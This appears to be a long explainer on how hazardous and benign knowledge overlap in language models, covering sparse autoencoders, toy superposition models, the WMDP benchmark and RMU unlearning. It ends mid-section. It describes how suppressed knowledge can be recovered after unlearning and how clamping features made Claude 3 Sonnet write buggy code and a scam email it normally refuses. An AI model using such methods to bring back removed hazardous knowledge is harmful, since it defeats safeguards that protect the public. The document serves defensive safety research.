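# How hazardous and benign concepts overlap inside neural networks

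## How a language model holds concepts, and what it means for two to overlap

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. By training on a vast amount of writing, it learns much of the content, such as how viruses multiply, how software fails, and how compounds react. Some of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same facts help a vaccine researcher and could help someone who wants to cause harm. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to delete the dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. Deletion can be precise if the hazardous knowledge has some parts of the network to itself, but if it uses the same parts as ordinary biology, deleting it will also remove some of that biology.

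### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the list through a stack of layers. The numbers a layer computes for a token are called the layer's activations for that token.

Each token has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. It starts out encoding the token and its position, and every component of the network then reads it, computes something and adds the result back, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out. The components come in two kinds. Attention heads read the vectors of the current token and the earlier ones, so they can carry information from one place in the text to another. MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron) work on one token's vector alone. If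 $h$ is that vector, an MLP layer performs the update

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream at any depth as the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added, leaving aside some rescaling between layers. A late layer can therefore use what a much earlier one added.

A network's weights are the numbers learned during training. They determine what each component reads and what it adds, and they stay the same for every text. Activations exist only while the network processes a particular text, and they change with every token.

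### Directions, features and dictionaries

A vector of activations is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. Most work in this field assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that meaningful concepts correspond to directions in that space. If a model has a direction for viral replication, text on the subject produces activations that are far along that direction, and pushing the activations further along it makes the output more about viral replication. The properties that a network represents in this way are called its features. Superposition is the related idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles to one another.

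Individual neurons are a poor place to look for features because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues compared a random subset of the features they had extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model, with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of those features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

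Their tool for extracting features was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of feature values, most of them zero:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature number $i$, $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a learned vector that picks out what the feature responds to, $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from those values:

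$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

$F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is another learned offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \rVert_2\right]$$

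where $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average over many activation vectors. The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Multiplying each value by the length of its direction closes a loophole: otherwise training could shrink the values and lengthen the directions to match, and the penalty would fall with nothing gained. Some newer SAEs drop this penalty and simply keep the $K$ largest values, an alternative that *LangFIR* (2026) describes.

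The dictionaries have many more features than the activations have dimensions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses dictionaries of about 32,000 features for GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, of which on average fewer than 300 are active on a given token. Reconstructions from their dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was therefore unexplained, so a concept with no feature in the dictionary may still be present in the model.

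One human concept can also be split across several features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a feature that responds almost only to apostrophes, so it is nearly monosemantic, the opposite of polysemantic. But it does not respond to every apostrophe, and other features respond to those in words like "we'll" and "don't". Someone who wanted to remove the concept "apostrophe" from this model would have to find all of these features, and the same is presumably true of "virology".

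A researcher can test what a feature does by changing its value. Ablation sets the value to zero, usually by subtracting the feature's contribution from the residual stream. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated the apostrophe feature, the main effect was that the model became less likely to predict a following "s". Clamping instead holds a feature at a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They also clamped a feature for errors in code to minus five times its maximum and gave the model a program with a bug. The model responded with the output the program would have produced without the bug. Unlearning experiments usually follow the method in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), which clamps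 a feature to a fixed negative value only where it is active. Farrell and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge is still in them.

### Four senses of overlap

There is no single answer to whether two passages on viral replication "overlap" inside a model. For example, a vaccine textbook might explain how a virus multiplies inside a cell, because some vaccine makers grow weakened viruses that way. A restricted document might describe the same general process and add details that are not public.

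Hazardous and benign biology texts both often use words like "virus", "host" and "cell", so a keyword filter would have trouble blocking the hazardous texts while letting the benign ones through. This overlap is in the text, so anyone can measure it without looking inside the model.

Two passages overlap in directions if they produce large activation values along the same directions. Our two passages probably share a direction for viral replication, but they may differ on others, such as a direction for classroom explanation. Vocabulary is an unreliable guide to this kind of overlap, as two features from Claude 3 Sonnet show. The code-error feature responds to the misspelling "rihgt" in three programming languages but not in a set of English walking directions, so passages can share a string without sharing a direction. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was the most active feature on the opening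 sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in every language that Templeton and colleagues show, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. A restricted document in Greek could activate the same direction as an English textbook while sharing almost no words with it.

A model can also process two pieces of knowledge by the same steps. Interpretability researchers call such a set of steps a circuit, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines as the path through attention heads and MLP layers that computes some behaviour. To answer where in the body a certain virus multiplies, the model has to register the name, retrieve what it has stored about that virus, and carry the result to the position where the answer will appear. The same heads might do this for a virus in the textbook and for one in the restricted document. The two facts would then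 overlap in processing steps even though their contents are quite different. Breaking the shared steps to remove the restricted fact would also remove every textbook fact that depends on them.

The last sense is overlap in weights. All text trivially shares most of a model's weights, since every token goes through every layer. For deletion, the relevant overlap is whether changing the weights on which the restricted answer depends also changes the textbook answer. Two passages can share a direction without overlapping in this way. Because components add to the stream, one neuron that responds to textbook prose and another that responds to laboratory reports could both write along the same viral-replication direction, and an engineer could disable one without changing the other.

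These distinctions matter in practice because removal tools work at different levels. Filtering the training data acts on text, clamping acts on directions, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) acts on weights. Researchers use "entanglement" to mean how much the knowledge to delete shares representations, processing steps or weights with the knowledge to keep. Some now try to score it before deleting anything.

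### Unlearning, and a benchmark for it

Unlearning needs someone to say what should go and what should stay. The usual way is with two bodies of text. The forget set stands for the knowledge to remove, and the retain set stands for the knowledge to keep. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, define the aim as

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

Here $p^*$ is the output distribution of an ideal model, retrained from scratch without the forget set. $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of output distributions that a given method can reach, $D$ measures the distance between two distributions, and $p_u$ is the distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ closest to $p^*$. Because the definition compares only outputs, a model that still encodes everything in the forget set but behaves as if it didn't could satisfy it perfectly. Ren and colleagues therefore distinguish methods that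 aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim to suppress it. They also note growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it in practice.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) released the standard test of hazardous scientific knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. A model that guesses scores about 25%. A public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues wrote proxy questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the sensitive knowledge, and had experts remove any that were too close to it. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions private as a check. One model, Zephyr-7B, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before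 and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy questions measure the sensitive knowledge, at least in biology. Li and colleagues note that a high score is still weak evidence of danger, since a model may know the pieces and be unable to put them together.

The benchmark includes forget and retain texts for biology and cybersecurity. The biology forget set consists of the research papers from which the questions were drawn. The retain set samples papers from general biology, leaving out the forget papers and using a keyword filter to exclude hazardous topics. Some of the separation between a model's activations on the two biology sets may therefore come from the difference in vocabulary that this filtering created. The cybersecurity sets are passages from the code-hosting site GitHub, found by keyword search. For chemistry, Li and colleagues measured knowledge but did not try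 to remove it, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

### RMU, the usual baseline

The same paper introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, RMU, the fine-tuning method against which most later ones compare themselves. It trains a copy of the model, $M_{\text{updated}}$, while the original, $M_{\text{frozen}}$, stays fixed. Both functions return the activations at one chosen layer, and the training loss has two terms:

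$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(x_r) - M_{\text{frozen}}(x_r) \rVert_2^2$$

On forget text $x_f$, the left-hand term pushes the activations towards $c\,\mathbf{u}$, a vector with random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and length set by $c$, so later layers receive something close to noise. On retain text $x_r$, the right-hand term holds the activations near their original values, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Training changes only the MLP weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. An earlier version of the method steered towards a direction meant to represent a novice's ignorance of the subject, but Li and colleagues found that the direction made no difference and that the gain came from making the activations larger. RMU therefore trains the model to recognise a kind of text and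 scramble the activations passed to later layers, rather than to find and erase a hazardous direction.

Much of the knowledge seems to survive RMU, although linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations, did little better than chance on the treated models. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a treated model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. Farrell and colleagues also cite work by Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of the lost knowledge by projecting a single direction out of the activations. Ren and colleagues therefore classify RMU as suppression.

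RMU is a useful baseline here because of its side effects. On Zephyr-7B it cut the WMDP biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the average on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The losses on MMLU varied widely by subject. College biology fell from 68.1% to 63.2%, but virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing, even though that section tests the kind of virology that students learn. Computer security dropped by 20 points and college computer science by one.

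One possible reason is that ordinary virology and the hazardous kind share directions or weights, so no edit of this type could remove the hazardous kind without damaging the other. Another is that Li and colleagues trained with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of their biology retain set, so little in the loss protected virology in particular. They chose Wikitext because the method worked better when the retain text was very different from the forget text; with similar text, the model tended to relearn what it was supposed to lose. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, suspect that this choice may lead RMU to treat all biology as dangerous. The small loss in college biology suggests that the damage is narrower than that, but the choice of Wikitext could still explain the virology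 score. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also pairs the WMDP forget texts with Wikitext and compares its own method with RMU.

Accuracy scores alone cannot show whether the loss came from a poor choice of retain text or from shared directions or weights. Better data might repair the loss if the retain text caused it, but shared directions or weights would limit what deletion can do. The experiments that follow all examine what else a model loses when someone removes hazardous knowledge from it, and why.

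## Small networks that pack many features into few dimensions

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so it is hard to check directly whether a hazardous one and a benign one share a direction. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the features themselves and using them to train a network small enough to inspect. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) took this approach, and its results became the standard picture of superposition.

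### Storing five features in two dimensions

Each input to their network is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent (its value is zero) with probability $S$, and otherwise it has a random value between 0 and 1. When $S$ is high, the features are sparse. Many features of language seem to be like this: few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, and few belong to a clause about music. The network has to compress the $n$ numbers into a shorter list of $m$ numbers and then rebuild the original:

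$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T} h + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the compressed vector $h$. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$, adds a learned offset $b_i$ (the bias) and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error between $x$ and $x'$, weighting some features more than others.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If every feature is always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four of them as two antipodal pairs, with the two directions in each pair pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, the network never stores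 more than two, however sparse the features are.

The ReLU makes a difference because of interference. When two directions are not at right angles, the presence of one feature changes the readout of the other. For inputs with a single active feature, at value 1, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\left(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\, \text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

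where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The left-hand sum is the error from features that the network fails to read back at full strength. The right-hand sum is the cost of interference, which is the false readout of an absent feature $j$ when feature $i$ is present. In an antipodal pair, $W_j \cdot W_i$ is $-1$, so the ReLU turns the false readout into zero and it costs nothing. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive interference.

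Pairing features this way causes errors when both members of a pair are present. Their contributions point in opposite directions, so if their values are equal, they cancel and the network detects neither feature. If each feature is independently present 10% of the time, both are present in only 1% of inputs, whereas a network that dropped one of them would make an error on 10%. The rarer the features, the greater the advantage of pairing them. As sparsity or importance varies, a feature jumps between having no direction, sharing one and having one to itself. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results in comments that appear with the paper.

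### Features that occur together

Hazardous and benign virology are not independent in this way, since they often appear in the same texts. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on groups of features that are always present together. With enough room, the features in a group were nearly at right angles to one another, and the overlaps were between features from different groups. With less room, the features in a group were side by side. With even less, two features $a$ and $b$ merged, so the network kept one direction for $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and lost the difference between them. Merging is the worst case for deletion, because no edit to those activations could then remove one feature and keep the other. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions.

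Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, ran this kind of experiment on real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words like "the". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings, such as sports terms, clustered together. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that language-model training often includes.

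Interference is often helpful in these networks. "December" adds to the readout of "Christmas", which is usually right because the two words tend to occur together. In a more extreme case, the network hardly reconstructs "Beatles" when it is the only input, but does fairly well when related words are also present. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles". Deleting the directions for the band members' surnames would therefore probably remove much of "Beatles" as well. A benign virology term might depend on its hazardous neighbours in the same way.

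In the 2022 paper, correlated features sat at right angles where there was room, whereas Prieto and colleagues found related words side by side. They attribute the difference to the data. In real text, much of the co-occurrence between words comes from a modest number of broad patterns, so a network can save on weights by storing those patterns. The made-up pairs in the 2022 paper had no such patterns. Room matters in both papers, since the month names in the Wikipedia networks also moved towards right angles as the number of dimensions grew. Language models have a great many features to fit in, and earlier studies had already found clusters of related features in them, so the side-by-side arrangement seems the better guess for hazardous and benign virology.

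### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, but this alone does not show that the models have more features than dimensions, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, with directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are at right angles and there are only as many features as dimensions. Projecting out the first direction removes the first feature and leaves the second unchanged, whereas switching off one neuron would halve the readout of both.

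The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* treats polysemanticity as the observation and superposition as one explanation for it. Another explanation is that the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, as in the example. Superposition does imply polysemanticity, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to several features.

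Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 100 features and 40 neurons to compute absolute values, and found both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. Many neurons responded mainly to one feature and more weakly to others. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most would mistake it for a monosemantic one. A count of polysemantic neurons is of little use to an engineer who wants to delete a feature by its direction, because the damage to other features depends on the angles between their directions and the deleted one.

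### The cost of deleting a direction

Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the direction of a hazardous feature and $\mathbf{v}$ the direction of a benign one, both of length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is $c = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. The simplest way to delete the hazardous feature is to project its direction out of every activation vector $\mathbf{h}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{u}$$

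Suppose a text activates only the benign feature, with strength $x$, so that $\mathbf{h} = x\mathbf{v}$. Before the edit, the benign readout $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is $x$. Afterwards it is

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}' = x - (cx)(c) = x\,(1-c^2)$$

The benign readout loses a fraction $c^2$ of its value, because the overlap $c$ enters once when the edit removes part of the benign vector and again when the readout measures what is missing. Small overlaps therefore cause little loss. The readout loses 9% at $c = 0.3$ and 81% at $c = 0.9$. The sign of $c$ makes no difference, so the benign readout also loses everything when the pair is antipodal ($c = -1$).

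If the hazardous feature is also active, with strength $y$, the benign readout is $x + cy$ before the edit and again $x(1-c^2)$ afterwards. The projection has removed the interference $cy$ along with some of the signal, so a researcher who measures the drop on such a text could easily overestimate how much benign knowledge the edit destroyed.

Hazardous knowledge is unlikely to fit in a single direction. If an edit removes several directions that are at right angles to one another, their losses add up:

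$$\text{loss} = c_1^2 + c_2^2 + \dots + c_k^2$$

If five hazardous directions are orthogonal to one another and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the benign direction $\mathbf{v}$, removing them erases 45% of the squared length of $\mathbf{v}$. Removing eleven such directions erases 99%. An edit can therefore be very damaging even when every pairwise cosine looks modest. If the hazardous directions overlap with one another, adding the squared cosines gives the wrong total, and the loss is instead the squared length of the part of $\mathbf{v}$ that lies in the space they span.

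Unrelated features overlap far less. Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have a typical cosine of $1/\sqrt{m}$. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, has 2,304 dimensions (Gemma Team, *Gemma 2*, 2024), so the typical cosine is 1/48, or about 0.02.

| Directions deleted | Cosine of each with the benign direction | Benign readout lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 random | about 0.02 | 0.04% |
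| 100 random | about 0.02 | about 4% |
| 1 related | 0.3 | 9% |
| 5 related, at right angles to one another | 0.3 | 45% |
| 1 closely related | 0.9 | 81% |

Training need not produce random directions, but *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds that overlaps between strongly represented features also scale as $1/\sqrt{m}$ in networks with many more features than dimensions. The number of directions that can stay this close to right angles is limited to about $m^2/2$ in one idealised arrangement, or some 2.7 million for Gemma 2 2B. Beyond that limit, some features must overlap more.

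Packing unrelated features into one space therefore adds little to the damage done by deleting one of them, at least at the width of a real model. Overlap between related concepts does more damage, because they can end up much closer together than chance would put them. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), which studies why repeated edits to a model's facts interfere with other facts, offers some evidence from real models. The overlaps it measured average zero but have heavy tails, so most are small and a few are large. That pattern would be expected if most facts are unrelated and a few are closely related, though the shape of the distribution alone doesn't show that the large overlaps are between related facts.

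A different linear edit can avoid projection's 81% loss at a cosine of 0.9, at the risk of disturbing other features. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that a linear edit can erase one direction and leave another unchanged, provided that the two don't lie on the same line. The edit rebuilds the benign feature from the part that it doesn't share with the hazardous feature, so it has to stretch that part by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two features. This factor is 1.05 at a cosine of 0.3, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7 at 0.99. Anything else that the model stores along the stretched part, including noise, grows with it.

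### Silencing a feature while its signal remains

Unlearning by fine-tuning usually penalises an output and leaves the weight changes to training, without choosing a direction to delete. Samanta and colleagues built a toy version in which a network compresses 16 features into 4 dimensions, with each feature present in 10% of inputs. The network has separate weights for writing features into the compressed vector (the encoder) and for reading them back out (the decoder and its biases). Feature B is the one to remove, and feature A is one to keep.

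They fixed the angle between the encoder directions of A and B by hand and trained the decoder to reconstruct the inputs. They then trained it for another 5,000 steps with a penalty on the output for B. The main sweep covers 15 cosines of that angle, from 0 to −1, with 100 random seeds for each, for a total of 1,500 models.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B gets a higher B output than a random input without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The average across 30 antipodal models was 0.853 before any intervention. Projecting out B's encoder direction lowered it to 0.499 but more than doubled the reconstruction error for A. Training with the penalty lowered it to 0.504 and left the error for A unchanged. The unchanged error follows from the design, because with the encoder frozen, changes to B's readout can't affect any other output.

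The signal for B survived suppression. In all 100 antipodal models of the sweep, the presence of B still raised the score that goes into the output ReLU, but the score mostly stayed below zero, so the output stayed at zero. When Samanta and colleagues restored a single number, the bias for B, to its value before suppression, the average AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was only partial. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the patched models detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

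Shrinking B's readout to one seventeenth of its size would have minimized the training loss and left the AUROC unchanged. In practice, training mostly pushed the score below the ReLU's threshold, which made the output zero even though the penalty didn't require that.

A different patch, which replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, also made the output for B much larger. But its AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing, because the patched output responded more strongly to A than to B. A researcher who checked only the size of the output for B would wrongly conclude that the patch had recovered B. A test of recovered knowledge therefore needs to include inputs that should produce no output.

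The angle between A and B hardly affected these results. After the bias patch, the average AUROC was between 0.810 and 0.817 at every cosine in the sweep, including zero. So deleting a direction does more damage when it overlaps with another, but in this network a feature without any overlap was just as easy to hide and recover. The sweep has no positive cosines, though, which seem most likely for related concepts. Antipodal pairs also look like a poor model of hazardous and benign virology. In another 1,200 runs, where training chose the encoder directions, A and B ended up nearly antipodal in 5% of runs when they occurred independently, and in 48% when they never occurred together.

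The patch stopped working once the encoder could also change. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder learn as fast as the decoder during suppression, the length of B's encoder direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023 in the antipodal models. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe on the compressed vector did little better, at 0.511. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still reached 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression, so the feature was much weaker but still present. Adding a small amount of noise to the vector reduced this probe to chance too.

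This fading did not require the penalty on B. In a follow-up, the researchers started from the suppressed models and trained only the other 15 outputs, and B's encoder direction shrank just as much. When they repeated the training with B set to zero in every input, the direction kept its full length. The direction shrank with B present because B was independent of the other features, so its contribution to the compressed vector was only noise for their readouts, and training removed it.

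Hazardous virology would carry some useful signal for a model that is learning ordinary virology. Samanta and colleagues note that if B were correlated with the features to keep, training on those features could reinforce part of B's contribution. This may be related to Li and colleagues' observation that, with RMU, retain text close to the forget text tended to bring the unwanted knowledge back. If so, the fading in the toy network is a best case, and concepts related to the ones being kept would be harder to weaken this way.

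### What carries over to language models

Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to appear in real networks, partly because researchers had already observed such mixtures there. They are much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes will appear, since some may occur only in the toy models.

The projection arithmetic holds for any vectors, so it applies to language models as well as toy models. But it measures only the size of one linear readout, and a 9% smaller readout need not mean 9% more wrong answers. Later layers may read a concept from several directions at once. Gemma 2 also rescales the vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP component, which could partly undo a uniform reduction.

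The hidden signal behind the ReLU is a less certain guide to other networks, because it depends on a sharp cut-off at zero. When Samanta and colleagues used GELU, a smooth alternative, suppression made the output for B about 20 times smaller but left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.851. The smaller output still separated inputs with B from inputs without it, so there was no hidden signal to uncover. Gemma 2 uses a relative of GELU. Depth also mattered, as the bias patch raised the AUROC only to 0.538 when the network had an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output.

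They also tried the bias patch on a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The average probability of the suppressed token rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035, but raising a token's bias always raises its probability, so the increase is not evidence of recovered knowledge. They do not claim that unlearning works the same way in large models, and finding out whether suppression leaves knowledge behind in a trained language model requires tests on such models. The toy models show that a network can hold a usable signal for a feature that no longer appears in its output, and that overlap can make it impossible to delete one feature without damaging another. How much deleting a hazardous concept damages a benign one depends on the cosine between their directions, and toy models can't be used to find that cosine for a real model.

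## Weapons-related features in the dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet

Measuring the cosine similarity between a hazardous concept and a benign one in a real model requires a direction for each. Sparse autoencoders supply millions of candidate directions. Templeton and colleagues searched the dictionary they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet for safety-relevant features and published a list that includes features for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

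### Searching three dictionaries

Researchers at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company released in March 2024. The dictionaries have about 1, 4 and 34 million features. A feature's name, such as 1M/814830, gives its dictionary and then its number in that dictionary. All three dictionaries use the residual stream halfway through the model, where the researchers expected to find abstract concepts. The training text resembled the model's pretraining data but included no conversations between a user and an assistant.

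There were too many features to read through, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with prompts. They gave the model a short text on a topic and looked at which features were most active. The top features often reflected punctuation or particular words, so the researchers also used sets of prompts, keeping the features that were active on all of them and inactive on contrasting ones. Claude models wrote some of the prompts and most of the short labels describing the features. The researchers also searched by looking at the nearest neighbours of a known feature and by using attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the model's next word.

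The most active features are often not the ones an answer depends on. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation changed the answer most, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. A search for the features most active on weapons prompts could therefore miss many that the model uses to answer questions about weapons.

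### What the labels cover

The appendix of "Scaling Monosemanticity" lists 14 features under weapons of mass destruction and catastrophic risks, two from the smallest dictionary (1M) and 12 from the largest (34M). Feature 1M/814830 is for discussion of biological weapons and warfare, and 1M/499914 is for enrichment and other steps in building a nuclear weapon. Feature 34M/18446190 is labelled "Biological weapons, viruses, and bioweapons". A separate group, on dangerous or criminal behaviour, includes 1M/271068, for descriptions of making weapons or drugs.

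Some of the labels cover both hazardous and ordinary subjects. "Viruses" covers much of medicine. Another feature on the weapons list responds to mentions of smallpox, and its label describes the epidemics the disease caused. A history of vaccination would probably activate that feature.

The labels are also imprecise. The main text describes 34M/25499719 as a feature for the production of biological weapons, while the appendix labels it "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons". The paper's examples are general remarks about why such weapons are a concern, which fit the appendix label better. Later work on Gemma also found mislabelled biology features.

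### A topic or know-how

The two labels for 34M/25499719 describe different things. A feature for the threat of biological weapons would be active on a newspaper article or treaty about them, neither of which would help anyone make a weapon. A feature for production might represent some of the know-how that unlearning is supposed to remove.

Dictionaries of this size are more likely to have features for topics, because rare concepts tend not to get a feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), estimated how often each appeared in the training text, and checked whether each dictionary had a feature for it. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was slightly below

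$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live features. The others are dead, meaning that they were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary | Dead features | Live features | Frequency for a 50% chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | about 1 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4M | 35% | about 2.7 million | about 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
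| 34M | 65% | about 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The largest dictionary has about 12 million, so it should include concepts that appear at least once in 12 million tokens, or roughly a hundred novels' worth of text. Biological weapons surely come up more often than that in news, fiction and history, but a technical detail that appears in only a few research papers is probably much rarer. The dictionaries would then have features for the hazardous topic but not for most of the hazardous details, even if the model knows them.

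Some of the model's knowledge has no corresponding feature in the dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They suggest that the model can represent such a concept by combining features, so that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. A hazardous detail could likewise be represented by a combination of individually harmless features, leaving no single feature to delete.

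The Kobe Bryant example also suggests that topic features help the model retrieve facts stored elsewhere. The five features with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. None of them represented the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California, which presumably comes from later layers. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for Bryant and the Lakers again had the largest effects, while those for California and Los Angeles had little effect. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

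Clamping a topic feature can still bring out know-how. Feature 1M/570621 responds both to discussions of security flaws and to code that contains them. With this feature clamped to five times its maximum, the model wrote a program with a memory error it would normally avoid. With a feature for scam emails clamped to ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email it would normally refuse to write. The model must already have been able to do both, so the clamps changed how it used its knowledge, but these results don't show where that knowledge is stored.

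The paper describes no such experiment with the features for biological or nuclear weapons. It leaves open which features must be active for the model to give advice on making such weapons. In one refusal that Anthropic traced in a note on its Transformer Circuits Thread, features for weapons activated a separate group of features for harmful requests, which suggests that the weapons features represented only the subject.

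Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of features like these. They would expect any model trained on varied text to have them, and they say their work doesn't show that any of the features are useful for safety. They also distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and lying. Similarly, a weapons feature shows that the model represents the subject, not that it could help someone build a weapon.

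### Specificity and the weak activations

A topic feature could still be useful for unlearning if it were active on the right texts. Two measures describe how close it comes to this:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{topic present} \mid \text{feature active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{topic present})$$

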